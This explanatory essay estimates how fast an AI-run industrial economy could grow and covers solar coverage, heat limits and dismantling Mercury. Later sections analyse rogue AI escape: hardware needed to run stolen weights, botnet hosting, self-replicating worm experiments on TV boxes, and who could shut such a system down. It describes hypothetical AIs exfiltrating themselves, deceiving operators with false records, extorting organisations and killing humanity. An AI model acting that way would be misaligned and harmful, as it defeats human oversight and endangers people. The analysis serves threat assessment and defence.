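The Earth has about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ square metres of land, including mountains and Antarctica. An ordinary solar panel produces about 200 watts per square metre in full sun, so panels over all of it would have a peak output of:

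1.5 × 10¹⁴ × 200 = 3 × 10¹⁶ watts

People have installed about 3 × 10¹² watts of solar panels, and over the past decade the total has doubled roughly every three years. Covering Earth's land would take 10,000 times as much, or a little over 13 doublings.

| Time per doubling | Time to cover all land |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 40 years |
| 1 year | 13 years |
| 1 month | 13 months |
| 1.5 days | 20 days |

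The bottom row is roughly what Bostrom's "days or weeks" would require, starting from today's panels. At any of these speeds, most of the land is covered near the end. Seven doublings before panels cover all the land, they cover less than 1 per cent of it. That leaves 21 years in which people can see what is happening if panels double every three years, but only seven months if they double every month.

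In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), designs a solar power system to grow as fast as possible. Instead of today's panels, it uses a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, slightly more than office paper. Robots unroll the film across the ground and staple it down. It lasts one year instead of 25, which is enough because the panels multiply every few weeks and each one only has to last until its successors are made.

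A panel's energy payback time is how long it must run to generate the energy that went into making it. If panels are the only source of power, they can't multiply faster than this. Today's silicon panels take about a year. Binder's film takes about ten days, including batteries for the night and power lines 1,000 kilometres long. After adding the factories and the delays in supplying them, he gets a doubling time of 16 days for that design, and between ten days and a month across the designs he compares. At 16 days per doubling, covering the land would take seven months.

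Some of the parts for this don't exist yet in the form needed. One battery catalyst has to last a year, but so far it has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Engineers can speed up ageing in a laboratory, but they may have to wait a year to be sure the catalyst lasts that long. Film over all the land would weigh about 15 billion tonnes, and its short lifetime means the robots would have to replace it every year.

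Metals would run short before the land did. Binder's design needs 5.3 billion tonnes of copper to cover all land, while known reserves come to just under one billion. By his own figures, the reserves would run out when panels covered less than a fifth of the land, though he says copper becomes a limit only when they cover most of it. Tin would run out at around the same stage, and caesium and iodine much earlier. An AI could get iodine from seawater, use aluminium for much of the wiring and choose a panel without caesium. These shortages would probably slow the work and change the design, but they don't seem likely to stop it.

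### The heat limit

Nearly all the energy that computers and factories use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. The average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin (15 °C), so a rough estimate of the effect of extra heat is:

new temperature = 288 × (1 + added heat ÷ absorbed sunlight)^(1/4)

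| Heat added | Warming |
|---|---|
| World energy use today | 0.01 °C |
| 100 times as much | 1 °C |
| 1,000 times as much | 11 °C |
| 10,000 times as much | 80 °C |

The formula leaves out changes in ice, cloud and water vapour, which would probably increase the warming. In the last row, the oceans are close to boiling. Energy Central points out that energy use would reach that level in 400 years if it kept growing tenfold per century. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) finds that growth in energy use of around 1 per cent a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years.

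*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about a paper by Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith, gives a much shorter time. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that growth of 15 per cent a year, the recent rate for AI's electricity use, would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. But they seem to apply that rate to all the energy people use, and AI accounted for only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. If AI's energy use alone grew that fast, the surface would reach that temperature decades later.

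How much heat is added to the Earth also depends on the source of the energy. Fusion plants release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atoms, and satellites that beam power down bring in energy from sunlight that would have missed the Earth. A solar panel on the ground uses light that was arriving anyway. Most of that light would have warmed the soil, and some of it now warms a computer instead. The panel adds heat mainly because it is darker than the ground it covers.

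Suppose land receives 200 watts of sunlight per square metre on average and reflects 25 per cent of it, while panels reflect 10 per cent. Covering all land would then add:

0.15 × 200 × 1.5 × 10¹⁴ = 4.5 × 10¹⁵ watts

By the formula above, this would warm the Earth by about 3 °C. Binder's panels would supply 6 × 10¹⁵ watts of electricity. Fusion plants that turned 40 per cent of their heat into electricity would have to release 1.5 × 10¹⁶ watts of heat to supply the same amount, which would warm the Earth by about 9 °C. An AI that wanted a lot of power on Earth and preferred to keep its machines cool would therefore have a reason to choose panels, even though they take up far more land.

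Heat would kill people well before it stopped the machines, so the heat limit doesn't protect them. The limit also gives a growing AI a reason to leave Earth, because in space it could add radiators along with its computers and shed the heat in every direction. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold on energy captured on Earth, and by a further factor of a billion if solar collectors in space captured all the Sun's energy.

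### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known calculation of how long it would take to build such collectors is in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a paper on how easily a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach. If this were easy, it would be more puzzling that no alien probes have arrived here. Six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch the probes. Armstrong and Sandberg proposed collecting this energy with a Dyson swarm made from the planet Mercury.

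They assumed that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything that nature does, including self-reproduction, and to automate any task at all. The rest of the calculation uses more specific assumptions:

- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch as useful power.
- A tenth of that power lifts material off the planet, and the rest goes into processing or is lost.
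- Half of the material is good enough to make collectors.
- It takes five years to turn mined material into working collectors in the right orbit.

A rough calculation shows why the estimated time to dismantle Mercury is so short. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, sunlight delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of collectors provides three billion watts of useful power. A tenth of that power can lift 33 kilograms of rock per second off the planet, or about five million tonnes in five years. Half of that rock makes 670 square kilometres of collectors, at the 3.9 kilograms per square metre that Armstrong and Sandberg allow. If each five-year round multiplies the collector area by 670, six rounds, or 30 years, are enough to cover a sphere around the Sun at that distance, which has an area of 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres. Armstrong and Sandberg's fuller calculation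 gives 31 years and 85 days, with most of the planet dismantled in the last four years.

The answer depends less on the assumptions than one might expect. The rough version would take about 46 years if only a hundredth of the power went into lifting, and about a century if each round took 20 years instead of five.

Heat is a more serious problem. Dismantling Mercury takes at least 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and since only a tenth of the power goes into lifting material, the whole project uses ten times that. Most of this energy would arrive in the last four years. If even 1 per cent of it stayed on Mercury as heat, the surface would have to reach about 4,000 °C to radiate it away, which is hot enough to boil iron. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the need to cool the planet's core but don't work it out. However, their design is heavier than necessary. It uses iron half a millimetre thick, and they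 think a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a frame of struts is more likely. The film would need only about a thousandth of Mercury's mass. So the date for dismantling Mercury is doubtful, but builders that can automate everything may still be able to make a swarm within decades.

Because each load of rock takes five years to become collectors, the swarm would still catch well under 1 per cent of the Sun's light when the last of Mercury was launched. Nearly all of the darkening on Earth would follow within the next five years. The Earth might not freeze, because the collectors would have to shed their heat and much of it would reach the Earth as infrared, unless the builders sent the energy elsewhere. But plants can't live on infrared, so people would lose their food whether or not the Earth froze.

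Keeping the Earth lit would reduce the swarm's output very little. Each collector could turn edge-on for about five hours whenever it passed between the Earth and the Sun. The builders couldn't leave a permanent hole instead, because nearly every collector's orbit would cross the plane of the Earth's orbit twice. Since the Sun is so much bigger than the Earth, the patch that has to stay clear is about 860,000 kilometres wide, and it contains 14 of every million collectors. That is a much larger share than the fraction of sunlight in Yudkowsky's argument about sparing the Earth, though collectors farther out could catch most of the light that got through. The collectors would have to keep turning edge-on for as long as anyone on Earth needed daylight.

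### Running the machines without people

These scenarios assume that the AI can keep its machines running. A solar panel starts as quartz. Furnaces turn the quartz into silicon, chemical plants purify it, and other factories grow it into crystals, slice it and make the slices into cells. Chips need even purer silicon and hundreds of further steps. The most advanced chips depend on machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, and it buys their parts from many suppliers. The factories also depend on mines, ships, power stations and the people who repair them.

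An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would kill the people who keep its computers running. Power stations would run out of fuel or shut down after faults that nobody fixed, and most data centres would stop within days or weeks. An early attack would therefore be irrational for nearly any goal that needs computers. For this reason, Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, spares enough people to run its data centres.

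An AI could avoid the problem by waiting until people had automated their own industry. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo described how this might happen. A company with a superintelligence would buy car factories, or form partnerships with their owners, and convert them to make robots. At first it would also hire millions of people. Unskilled workers could build factories while the AI watched through their phones and told them where each part went. As more robots arrived, the company would need fewer workers. The AI would not need to hide during any of this, because everyone involved would be paid.

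The AI could also rebuild from salvage. Suppose everyone died, and a single AI about as clever as the best human engineers survived on one chip, with its own solar panel and two robots. Panels and chips can last for decades, and empty houses and data centres would contain a huge number of both. Each chip the robots found and connected would run another copy of the AI, and the copies could build more robots out of scrap. The AI would eventually have to make new chips, but it could use simpler methods than people do. An electron beam can draw finer patterns than ultraviolet light, but too slowly for any company to profit from it on a large scale. An AI without competitors could make up for the slowness by filling warehouses with these machines.

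If 5 per cent of the salvaged chips failed every year, a fifth would still work after 30 years, which would give the AI time to finish automating industry. But the example makes some generous assumptions. The AI must fit on very little hardware, whereas today's best models need several specialised chips wired closely together. The panel has to work without the electricity grid, and many rooftop systems switch off when the grid fails. Most importantly, the two robots must be able to repair each other from the first day, because the factories that made their motors and gears have just lost their staff. The AI would therefore have to be quite good at physical work already.

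Almost complete automation would not be enough either for an AI that had killed everybody, because its factories would stop with no one to do the remaining tasks. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that a few tasks only people could do wouldn't hold growth back for long. If people still had to do one task in twenty, those who had lost their jobs in the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers. This is a good argument for an economy with people in it, but it depends on having those workers.

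### How fast an automated economy could grow

Today a country gains little by building factories it can't staff. If robots did all the work, factories could produce more factories and the robots to run them, and output would grow exponentially. In the mid-20th century, John von Neumann worked out the maximum growth rate of such an economy. That rate depends on how long the machines take to duplicate themselves and the mines and power stations that supply them.

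Binder calculated this rate from the American government's tables of what each industry buys from every other. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, he assumes AI that can do human work and operate robots, but no superintelligence and no other new technology. Factories run around the clock, except for maintenance, and put all their output into growth. They could then double in about ten months. Allowing for poorer ores, more expensive energy and the time it takes to build things, the growth rate falls to 0.59 a year:

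doubling time = 0.69 ÷ 0.59 = 1.2 years

Robots make little difference to this figure because they pay for themselves quickly. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour recovers its price in six weeks. An economy that put only half of its output into growth would double every 20 months. An economy that gave up fossil fuels at today's production costs would take closer to two years than one to double.

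Other researchers who assume full automation have reached similar figures, including Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). The paper also uses the speed at which living things reproduce to estimate how fast machines might eventually copy themselves. Kokotajlo made the same comparison, telling Rodriguez that grass doubles in a few weeks and algae in a few hours. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that a superintelligence could probably improve on evolution, so biology shouldn't count as an upper limit. Binder finds the comparison with algae less convincing because algae can't generate electricity or carry energy over long distances.

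The economy would take several years to reach these speeds because it now makes a lot of consumer goods and services and comparatively few machine tools. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, Binder estimates that energy production would take four to five years to double after full automation, and about half as long to double again. Panels on all land would supply 300 times the world's present energy use, which is a little over eight doublings. If the first two took about six and a half years and the rest took one to two years each, the whole process would take 13 to 19 years. This is slower than in *AI 2027*, where the robot economy runs out of room within a few years.

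Critics doubt several parts of this calculation, of which mining is the easiest to defend. As the best ores ran out, miners would have to dig up more rock for each tonne of metal, but mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost have a small effect. Oil is an exception, and Binder expects cheap reserves to be gone once the economy has grown severalfold. Construction matters more, because most factories take one to two years to build and the material in them produces nothing until they are finished. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robots working around the clock could cut the usual time to between three and six months.

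Chips are harder to assess. In the discussion of *Part 1*, one participant expects advanced chip production to be the main bottleneck. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the machinery an economy needs, and that companies can make up for long delays by expanding the industry earlier. The participant doubts that spending more would speed up such a complicated business. The objection has some force, because a shortage of even a cheap part can stop a production line. Binder also admits that grouping chips with other products in his tables might hide the problem.

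Testing could also slow the expansion. Binder's one-year estimate avoids this problem by using methods that already work, but panels that double in weeks would need new materials and processes. Intelligence doesn't always produce these quickly. Manufacturers still make titanium by an old, energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed. A superintelligence would probably need fewer attempts than people, but it would still have to wait for each test to finish.

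Another participant asked who would want all these products, since nobody needs a new car every other day. The reply was to imagine landing on an alien planet and building automated factories there. The factories can keep doubling whether or not the local animals want what they make. If the animals have something useful, the builder can trade with them, trick them, push them out or kill them. This is rather chilling, but it is correct about the economics, because growth needs an owner, human or not, who wants more factories.

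Grilo (2026) says in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder has shown an industrial explosion to be possible but has said very little about how likely it is. This criticism is fair, because Binder's figure is a maximum rate for a fully automated economy. He also expects regulation to slow the process, though he doubts that every country would hold back.

### What robots can do now

Robots are improving quickly but are still a long way from running a mine or a chip factory. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. Binder notes that newer systems, trained on recordings of people operating machines by remote control, can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Longer jobs are harder because mistakes add up. A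 robot that succeeded at each step 95 per cent of the time, and couldn't correct its mistakes, would finish a 20-step job about 36 per cent of the time.

According to Binder, general-purpose language models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. He expects that an AI that could do every remote job could also operate a robot. Remote work such as animation and mechanical engineering already requires spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects will move. He also points out that people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used them to perform surgery. This is good evidence that the hardware can do skilled work, but humans operated those machines, so it doesn't help much in predicting how soon an AI could control them as skillfully.

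There are also very few humanoid robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Factories made about 570,000 robotic arms that year, but production was doubling only every eight years.

Precision reducers are the parts most likely to run short. These are sets of gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, and a humanoid needs one at every major joint. The world's entire output of suitable reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Makers of reducers can expand more easily than makers of chips because they work to tolerances of micrometres instead of nanometres and don't need dust-free rooms. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money isn't a constraint,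 and two years or more in most Western countries.

Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots suddenly become good enough to replace most manual workers at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible, but that more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. In *AI 2027*, factories are making a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, by the end of 2028. That is above the plausible range and two years earlier. The figures aren't quite comparable, because *AI 2027* counts robots of every kind, while Denain and Rivière count only humanoids, assume that humans manage the expansion, and leave out robots that build robots. But a superintelligence that took charge in 2028 would start with the same factories and shortage of gears.

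## Calculations of where copies could run and whether they could be removed

An escaped AI would need computers long before it needed robots or factories. In the autumn of 2026, AI researchers and security experts argued publicly about whether it could find enough computers and whether people could then remove it.

### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei started the argument in September 2026 with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He imagined a swarm of agents as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face in July, but more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), such a swarm might seize the whole internet and hold it with a "persistent botnet". Amodei put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, though Ortutay reported it as billions.

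Sabin (2026) noted in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that he gave few details of how this would happen. Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, because it is made up of so many separate networks and technologies. Dhamani thought it more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice.

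Amodei's forecast is hard to believe if "take over" means controlling every device. If 20 billion devices are online, even an enormous botnet of ten million would have only one in two thousand. But an attacker can do a lot of damage without controlling much. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would only have to compromise a few widely used software suppliers to have effects around the world. In 2024, a faulty update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, although nobody had attacked the company. The forecast is much more plausible if "take over" means being able to cause such disruption repeatedly, from machines that nobody manages to clean up.

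Other experts rejected the forecast. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that anyone can invent such plots if they don't have to show the steps. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, sees a pattern that has recurred in American cybersecurity debates for thirty years, in which experts treat a catastrophe as inevitable and journalists treat the experts' worry as evidence. An executive's fear is therefore weak evidence by itself. Whether the fear is justified depends on what hardware an AI needs and who can take that hardware away.

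### Directing a botnet and living on one

An AI can direct a botnet from a data centre, or it can run on the botnet itself. In the first case, the hijacked devices, such as cameras and routers, need only a small program that carries out the AI's commands. Almost any device can run that program, so the botnet can be huge, but the AI can no longer direct it if somebody switches off the model in the data centre. In the second case, the hijacked machines run the model, so there is no central computer to switch off, but the machines need enough memory and processing power.

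Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, made an objection to Amodei that depends on this difference. He told Sabin that ordinary botnets cost their owners almost nothing to run, whereas an AI swarm needs models and computing, which he called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If the swarm uses a commercial model, he said, the company can watch it and cut it off, and if it uses a freely available one, somebody has to pay for the computing.

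Lee is right about a botnet that an AI merely directs, but when a botnet hosts its own AI, its victims pay for the computing. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype virus that researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the company ServiceNow had already built. It runs its AI on the graphics chips of the computers it infects and uses the AI to work out how to infect more. Part of the constraint Lee describes therefore holds only if hijacked machines are too weak to run a useful model.

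### A terabyte and eight chips

The trillion-weight model from the start of the scenario, with one byte per weight, makes a convenient test case. Moving its one-terabyte file is the easy part:

| Connection | Time to send the file |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second, common in data centres | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 20 megabits per second, a typical home upload | 4.6 days |

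To run at full speed, the model has to fit into the fast memory of its chips. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes. Seven of them hold 987 gigabytes, which is just too little. Eight hold 1,128, which leaves some room for the data the model produces as it runs. Manufacturers sell servers with eight of these chips. Each server uses about ten kilowatts, as much as about eight American homes, so it would be difficult to hide in a garage but easy to overlook in a data centre.

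Larger models need proportionally more chips. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) mentions estimates of more than five trillion weights for some frontier models. Five trillion weights at one byte each would take 36 chips, or five servers. Clippy's fifty terabytes in Gwern's story would need 355 chips, so the badly built website it escaped to could have stored the file but almost certainly couldn't have run it. Sable's eight terabytes would need 57 chips, and its 2,000 stolen GPUs could run about 35 copies if they were H200s.

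John Thickstun's objection that today's smartest models need massive data centres just to run is therefore too strong. Companies need massive data centres because they train new models and serve millions of customers at once. An escaped model would at first need only enough hardware to run one copy, and a few servers would be enough.

### Splitting a model across home computers

Suppose the AI can't get a proper server and spreads itself over 100 home computers instead, each with a graphics card that holds ten gigabytes of the model. A language model works in layers, and each layer needs the result of the one before. To produce a single piece of text, the first computer does its share of the work and sends the result to the second, and so on until the hundredth. Say that each computer takes 0.02 seconds to read its part of the weights and 0.01 seconds to send the result, which then takes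 0.05 seconds to cross the internet:

100 × (0.02 + 0.01 + 0.05) = 8 seconds per piece of text

The eight-chip server would need about 0.03 seconds per piece. A thousand-word answer, or roughly 1,300 pieces, would take the server 40 seconds and the home computers nearly three hours. The computers can't start on the next piece early, because it depends on the piece before. Some models use only part of their weights for each piece, which would shorten the time needed to read the weights but not the time needed to send results over the internet.

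Home computers are also unreliable. If each one is switched on and connected 99 per cent of the time, all 100 are available at once only 37 per cent of the time. The AI would need to keep each part on several computers and be able to switch between them in the middle of a computation.

Such a network can still do a fair amount of work. The first computer can start on a new job while the second works on the previous one, so the 100 computers could handle several hundred jobs at once, though no single job would finish any faster. That might suit an AI writing fraudulent emails, but the slowness would be a serious handicap against defenders who can change a network's settings within minutes.

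### How much hardware there is

Thickstun is right that only a small share of the world's computers could host such a model, but that share is still a large number of machines. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimated from chip sales that the world had AI computing power equal to more than 15 million H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip about as fast as the H200 but with less memory. If these chips were all H200s, they would fill nearly two million eight-chip servers. The total has grown quickly since. An escaped AI would need only one of these servers to survive, so its pursuers would have to check all of them.

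A few American companies, chiefly Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, probably own more than half of this hardware. That should make a search easier, since they could check a large share of the world's AI chips by examining their own machines. But they rent many of these chips to customers, who have good reasons to keep their work private. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, 2026) also point out that running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could host a model are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than those that could train one.

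Nobody knows how many chips a superintelligence would need. If it needed 10,000, it could run only in large data centres, where the owners would probably notice such heavy use of their most expensive equipment. Hardware limits would protect much more against an AI like that than against one that fits on a single server.

### Renting, stealing and borrowing

Anthony Aguirre told Ortutay that a model leaving its developer could start on cloud computing that it either paid for or used at a customer's expense. It could then hack into more hardware or get hold of money such as Bitcoin, he said.

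The cost of renting servers is not a great obstacle. Cloud companies charge roughly $2.50 an hour for each H200 chip, so an eight-chip server costs $20 an hour, or about $175,000 a year. Many American programmers earn that much. A model that can do a programmer's job for dozens of customers at once could earn the rent through paid work if it could pass for a legitimate contractor.

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR made an early attempt to estimate how large such a population of AIs could grow. It estimated that AI agents would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they had 5 per cent of the market for a common fraud, in which criminals pose by email as a company's manager or supplier and ask for a payment. Cloud companies might refuse to serve the agents, but they could set up shell companies or buy gaming graphics cards in shops. METR thought such cards provided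 about 10 per cent of the computing power then available for running AI. After talking to experts, it concluded that agents using known methods of staying anonymous could probably hide most of their computers from the authorities. It found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication.

At the rental price above, $200 million a year would pay for about 1,100 servers, or one in every 1,700 of the world's supply. If each server ran a few dozen copies, there would be tens of thousands of agents. This would be a very large criminal organisation, but it would have far less computing power than the companies and governments trying to stop it. METR's figures make a good case that a capable rogue AI could survive, but a much weaker one that it could take over, since that would require its population to keep growing after everyone knew about it.

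People might also host an AI willingly, because they sympathised with it or thought they had installed a useful assistant. It wouldn't have to break into their computers.

An agent might also copy itself without its weights, as METR's 2023 threat model allowed. The post *personality self replicators* describes agents that copy the tiny files containing their instructions and memories, which together define how they behave, and run on whatever model they can reach. A project called Moltbunker advertised a network with no central operator where agents could install copies of themselves. According to the post, Moltbunker is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but somebody could build a working version fairly soon. Such agents would be much harder to cut off if a model that anyone can download were good enough to replace the commercial ones.

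### Shrinking models

Hardware needs are also falling. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated that each year developers need only about a sixth as much computing as the year before to reach a given level of ability. If model sizes fell as quickly, the one-terabyte model would have an equally capable successor of 167 gigabytes after one year and one of 28 gigabytes after two, small enough to fit on a single high-end gaming card. If sizes only halved every year, reaching that point would take about five years.

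But Ho and colleagues measured the computing used to train a model, which is only loosely related to the computing needed to run it. Better training data can produce a more capable model of the same size, which takes as many chips to run. Developers can also train a small model for longer, so that training takes more computing and running the model takes less. And a small model may have to reason at great length to match a larger one, which uses up some of the computing saved by its size.

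A superintelligence that needed 10,000 chips would fit on one eight-chip server after about four years if efficiency improved sixfold each year. Until then, it could run only in large data centres, unless it found the improvements sooner itself, which people expect a superintelligence to be good at. Its opponents would also benefit from these gains. When a dangerous model fits on a gaming card, a company with a million data-centre chips can run a much more capable one, though this helps only if the company's own AI is on the company's side.

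### Fifteen television boxes

In October, Anthropic staff tried to show that an AI might not need good hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) tested small models on the kind of cheap internet-connected device that botnets often use.

To find out whether such devices could run a useful model at all, they divided a version of Gemma 4, a freely available Google model with 26 billion weights, among 15 Android television boxes with four gigabytes of memory each. The boxes cost about $55 apiece, or $825 in total. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, gives the speed as 0.39 pieces of text a second, so a thousand-word answer takes nearly an hour. This is faster than the 100 home computers in the example above, mainly because the model is about forty times smaller.

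In another experiment, Zhou and Freeman started an AI worm on one of eight simulated Android devices. A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without human help, and this one had to find the other devices, copy itself to them and get a model running on each. Nolan reports that GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four trials out of five. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. When earlier copies left notes for later ones, these models' success rate at the setup task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent.

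The models small enough to run on television boxes couldn't complete the task, which only a larger model did. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up. They write that if small models keep improving at their past rate, one should match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and small self-replicating AIs may be possible soon after.

Spreading was easier in the test than on the real internet because the devices had a debugging connection that required no password. Zhou and Freeman therefore treat the results as an upper limit, and they acknowledge that nobody yet has a "full rogue replicator". Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AIs with instructions to spread. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than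 a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). His suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic sells access to its own models and competes with the free ones it was warning about.

Many cheap devices on the real internet are badly secured too, so Kurtzer's complaint about the unlocked devices matters less than it seems. His complaint about the instructions matters more for the doom scenario. An AI that spreads because somebody told it to is a new kind of malware. The experiment gives no reason to think a model would spread against its makers' wishes, though it suggests what could happen if one tried.

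Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more troubled, because an AI worm could improvise. An ordinary worm works only on the devices its author prepared it for. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model with nine billion weights got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

Saxton tried a much smaller model, with one billion weights, on the cheap computer that controls some of the lights in his house. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices. It followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and doesn't exist. This was one evening's test of a very small model, but an AI that makes such mistakes won't be able to plan a takeover of the Earth. A worm made of small models could be a costly nuisance for years with no prospect of taking over. It would become more dangerous if it got into data centres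 and could run a more capable model. Zhou and Freeman raise that possibility, but Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that their experiments didn't demonstrate it. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes how researchers at Palisade Research had larger models copy themselves between vulnerable test machines.

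### Cleaning faster than it spreads

Zhou and Freeman expect a worm on such weak hardware to double in number every few days. Whether it keeps growing depends on how quickly people clean the infected devices:

daily growth rate = 1 ÷ (days to infect another device) − 1 ÷ (days until somebody cleans it)

Suppose each infected device infects another every four days on average.

| Average time until somebody cleans a device | What happens |
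|---|---|
| Never | The number doubles every 2.8 days |
| 8 days | It doubles every 5.5 days |
| 4 days | It stays the same |
| 3 days | It halves every 8.3 days |

If nobody cleans infected devices, the worm spreads from one device to ten million in about nine weeks. If defenders clean each device after eight days on average, it takes 18 weeks. If they cut the average to three days, the worm dies out, even if they never find a central computer to switch off.

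Three days is a short time in which to clean an infected television box, because most owners would never notice the infection and the makers of off-brand devices often release no security updates. Internet providers can help by blocking the traffic of infected homes, and a worm that moves a large file is easier to spot than one that fits in a few kilobytes. The formula also assumes that a cleaned device stays clean. If the device still has the same weakness, the worm can infect it again, and an AI that found new weaknesses as defenders fixed the old ones could keep reinfecting devices for a long time.

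### Who could switch it off

An AI in a data centre has an owner, a landlord and an electricity supplier, and any of them might stop it. Colgan and colleagues studied how this would work in the United States. They arranged the options in order, from the most precise to the most drastic:

| Action | Who takes it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for signs of trouble | The developer, or a company using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing |
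| Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | The developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses or can't be reached, and a court order takes time |
| Order networks to cut it off | Internet carriers and exchanges | A single missed connection is enough |
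| Cut the electricity | The power company or government | Backup power keeps it running, or it has computers abroad |

They illustrate this with a moderately capable AI that a medium-sized company has adapted for computer security work. The developer licensed the model to the company and has no control over it. Over several weeks, the AI gets into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and extracts payments it describes as consulting fees. It gives the company false records, so everything looks normal.

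Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and legally cut the power to a system like this. In two recent cases, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on their own backup supply. If the companies involved refused to act, the best route to a shutdown would be through the courts. Officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a clear emergency, so the difficult cases are those where people still disagree about how serious the danger is.

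Multiplying the chances of these failures would be a mistake because they are not independent. A capable AI could cause several of them at once by deceiving the people who would have to give the order. But each of these people might notice something wrong, so an AI that has to deceive a developer, a landlord and a power company has more chances to slip up than one that has to deceive only its developer.

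The analysis assumes that the AI can't quickly move elsewhere. The test-case model's file would take 13 minutes to send, so if the AI had an account ready at another company, it could be running in another country before a lawyer had reviewed the order. Having one provider cut off the AI would work only if it had nowhere else to go or if the other providers cut it off at the same time.

### Options for the whole planet

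If an AI had already spread around the world, governments might consider much more extreme measures. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three for the RAND Corporation, an American think tank: destroying electronics with nuclear explosions high above the Earth, shutting down the entire internet, and releasing specialised AI to fight the rogue one. He chose measures that a single country could in principle carry out quickly.

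A nuclear explosion in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that can damage electrical equipment far away. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* describes a 1962 test in which the United States learned this by accident. The bomb exploded about 400 kilometres above the Pacific and put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away.

The pulse reaches only places with a direct line of sight to the explosion. From a height of 400 kilometres, that is:

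400 ÷ (2 × 6,771) ≈ 3 per cent of the Earth's surface

Covering the whole planet would take at least 34 explosions, and more in practice because the circles they cover would overlap and the pulse is weaker towards the edges. The explosions would damage power grids, water pumps and hospitals along with the AI's computers. A server in a metal enclosure or a disk in a drawer might survive. Governments would inflict on their own countries much of the harm they feared from the AI, and they couldn't be sure they had removed every copy.

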